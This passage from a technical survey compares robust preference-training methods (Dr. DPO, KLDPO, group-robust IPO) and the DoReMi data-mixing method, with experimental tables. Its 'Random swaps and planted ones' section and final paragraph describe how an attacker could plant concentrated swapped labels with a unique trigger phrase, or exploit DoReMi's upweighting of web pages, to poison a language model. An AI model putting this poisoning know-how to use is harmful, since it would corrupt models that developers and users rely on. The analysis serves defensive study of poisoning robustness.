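With β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the labels. That average is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the majority's choice, so the loss is lowest when p is 100%. This completely corrects the other 20% of labels if they are errors, but completely overrides them if they come from people with different preferences, as the median did with Hashimoto and colleagues' 10% minority. KLDPO moves the model toward an even split, which protects the minority but also lets a fifth of the labels cancel most of the effect of the other four fifths.

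### Experiments with swapped labels

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic HH, a collection of about 170,000 dialogues between people and AI assistants. They randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 40% of the training pairs, then trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The next table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked in the same order as the label. It also includes rDPO, an earlier method that corrects the loss for an assumed rate of swaps.

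| Swapped pairs | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO performed best at every noise level, but it already led DPO by 2.6 points with no added swaps, and its lead was only one point larger with 40% swaps. Over the whole range, its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO. Most of the benefit therefore has little to do with the added noise. The researchers suggest that the original dataset already contains wrong labels, and point out that rDPO had also done better on it with an assumed swap rate of 10%. That is plausible, but some of these "wrong" labels could be minority preferences, and losing them would hardly change an average over test pairs.

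In another test, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% without added swaps to 49.0% with 40% swapped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. It is hard to see why Dr. DPO would improve when 40% of the labels are wrong, since a method that resists noise should only decline less than others. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. On LLaMA2-13B, a larger model, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons and DPO won 59.1%.

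The best β′ fell as the noise rose, as expected if more noise calls for stronger discounting. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default but acknowledge some applications may need tuning. Tuning requires a judgment about how many labels are wrong, and trimming and DORO need the same outside information.

They distinguish swapped labels from low-quality responses, which they argue DPO can already handle. When they trained the reference model on poor responses, a smaller β worked better because it lets the trained model move further from the reference. This setting does not help with swapped labels. With 40% of pairs swapped, no β they tried brought DPO back to its performance on clean data.

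### Experiments with shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it as the reward moved toward anger. DPO did best when the evaluation closely matched the training preferences and got much worse as the two diverged, while the robust methods, KLDPO and WDPO, stayed stable. The researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of objectives such as truthfulness and complexity. There, both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation objectives, including three not used in training.

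Their third test used general benchmarks. For each prompt, they generated ten responses, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The table shows three of the six benchmarks:

| Model and method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
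| 3 billion, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion, KLDPO | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

(KLDPO used τ = 0.005 throughout.) The gains on instructions and mathematics are large, though the 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.10 on multistep reasoning.

These conditions favored giving high-loss pairs more weight. Pairing the best of ten responses with the worst makes a label that contradicts the reward model very unlikely, so a high loss nearly always meant that the model had something to learn. In human preference data, a high loss may instead come from a wrong label. The three-pair example suggests that even a few swapped labels could dominate KLDPO when τ is small.

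Ramesh and colleagues used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They treated each country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. They then trained Gemma-2B with ordinary IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and with a group-robust version of IPO. Over five runs, the group-robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group, and smaller differences between countries.

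The algorithm gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five, so the weights followed difficulty rather than rarity. The method is designed to do this, but a country whose labels were merely noisier would also look difficult, as the noisy group did in Piratla and colleagues' experiment. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that its focus on the worst group may lower average performance.

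### Random swaps and planted ones

The noise experiments with Dr. DPO swap labels at random. When 40% of all labels are swapped this way, the correct order still has a majority on nearly every kind of prompt. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 moves toward the majority order, so it can recover the correct one. Deliberate poisoning may not leave the correct order with that majority.

An attacker can concentrate the swaps on one topic instead of spreading them evenly. With 1% of the dataset, an attacker could supply most of the labels on a topic that makes up less than 1% of it. Dr. DPO would then move toward the attacker's preference order and discount the genuine labels as noise. If the swapped pairs all contain a phrase that occurs nowhere else, no correct labels contradict them. Their losses would be high at first only to the extent that the model applies what it has learned from other prompts. Good results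 at 40% random noise are therefore weak evidence of resistance to 1% of planted labels.

KLDPO would give such pairs extra weight until the model had learned them. The group method would also give them extra weight if they raised their group's average loss enough. An attacker who can choose the group label could pick a small group to make this happen.

### DoReMi and the choice of pretraining data

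In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers have to decide how much of that text should come from each domain, such as web pages, books or computer code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to make this decision, with the domains as groups:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
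2. Train a second small model, the proxy, by group DRO. At each step, increase the weight of domains where the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's loss.
3. Average the domain weights over all the steps.
4. Draw a new dataset according to these averages, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

The second step subtracts the reference loss because some text is hard for any model to predict. This is close to minimax regret, with a trained model in place of the best possible one. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.5 on chat logs and 2.0 on legal texts, while the reference model has losses of 3.4 and 1.5. Weighting by raw loss would put more weight on the chat logs, but the excess losses are 0.1 and 0.5, so DoReMi shifts weight to the legal texts.

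Xie and colleagues tested each part of the difference separately, choosing domains by the proxy's loss alone, which favors the hardest text, or by a low reference loss alone, which favors the easiest. Neither version matched the full method.

The main experiment used small models with 280 million parameters and a large one with 8 billion, trained on The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains. DoReMi raised average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks by 6.5 points over the collection's default mixture. It reached the default mixture's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model. Losses fell in all 22 domains, including those whose share had shrunk. The researchers suggest that very easy and very random domains need few examples, and that training on the domains in between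 also helps with the others.

Later comparisons are less favorable. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared existing mixing methods, including DoReMi, on six combinations of domains. None consistently beat giving every domain an equal share, which requires no extra training, and the worst result was 6.9 points higher in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). The comparison used average perplexity, whereas DoReMi minimizes the worst excess loss, so the results do not show that DoReMi fails at its own objective, but they do cast doubt on its practical benefit. *Aioli* also shows that DoReMi's update implicitly assumes that training on a domain lowers the loss only on that domain. The update therefore ignores the transfer between domains that DoReMi's inventors credit for part of its success.

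DoReMi's weights are also sensitive to the setup. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that the share DoReMi gives to scientific papers from one archive fell from 25.1% to 5.7% as proxy training grew from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) reports that, at the largest computing budget, the loss on mathematics problems was 2.42 when DoReMi started from equal shares, but about 1.47 when it started from either of two other mixtures. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that DoReMi's weights oscillate during training.

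DoReMi remains in use despite these problems. The best configuration in *HERMES* (2026) combined DoReMi's weights with a text-quality filter, but there was no matching run with equal weights, so the comparison could not show that DoReMi was necessary.

DoReMi changes the weight of whole domains, including any poisoned text in them. On The Pile, it raised the share of general web pages from 11.2% to 60.6% and cut that of the scientific archive from 10.5% to 0.4%. A poisoned web page would therefore appear about 5.4 times as often as under the default mixture, and a poisoned paper about a thirtieth as often. This shift favors an attacker because almost anyone can publish a web page. The size of the effect depends on the proxy model. For example, when the proxy had one billion parameters instead of 280 million, DoReMi gave the largest increase to a different collection of web text.
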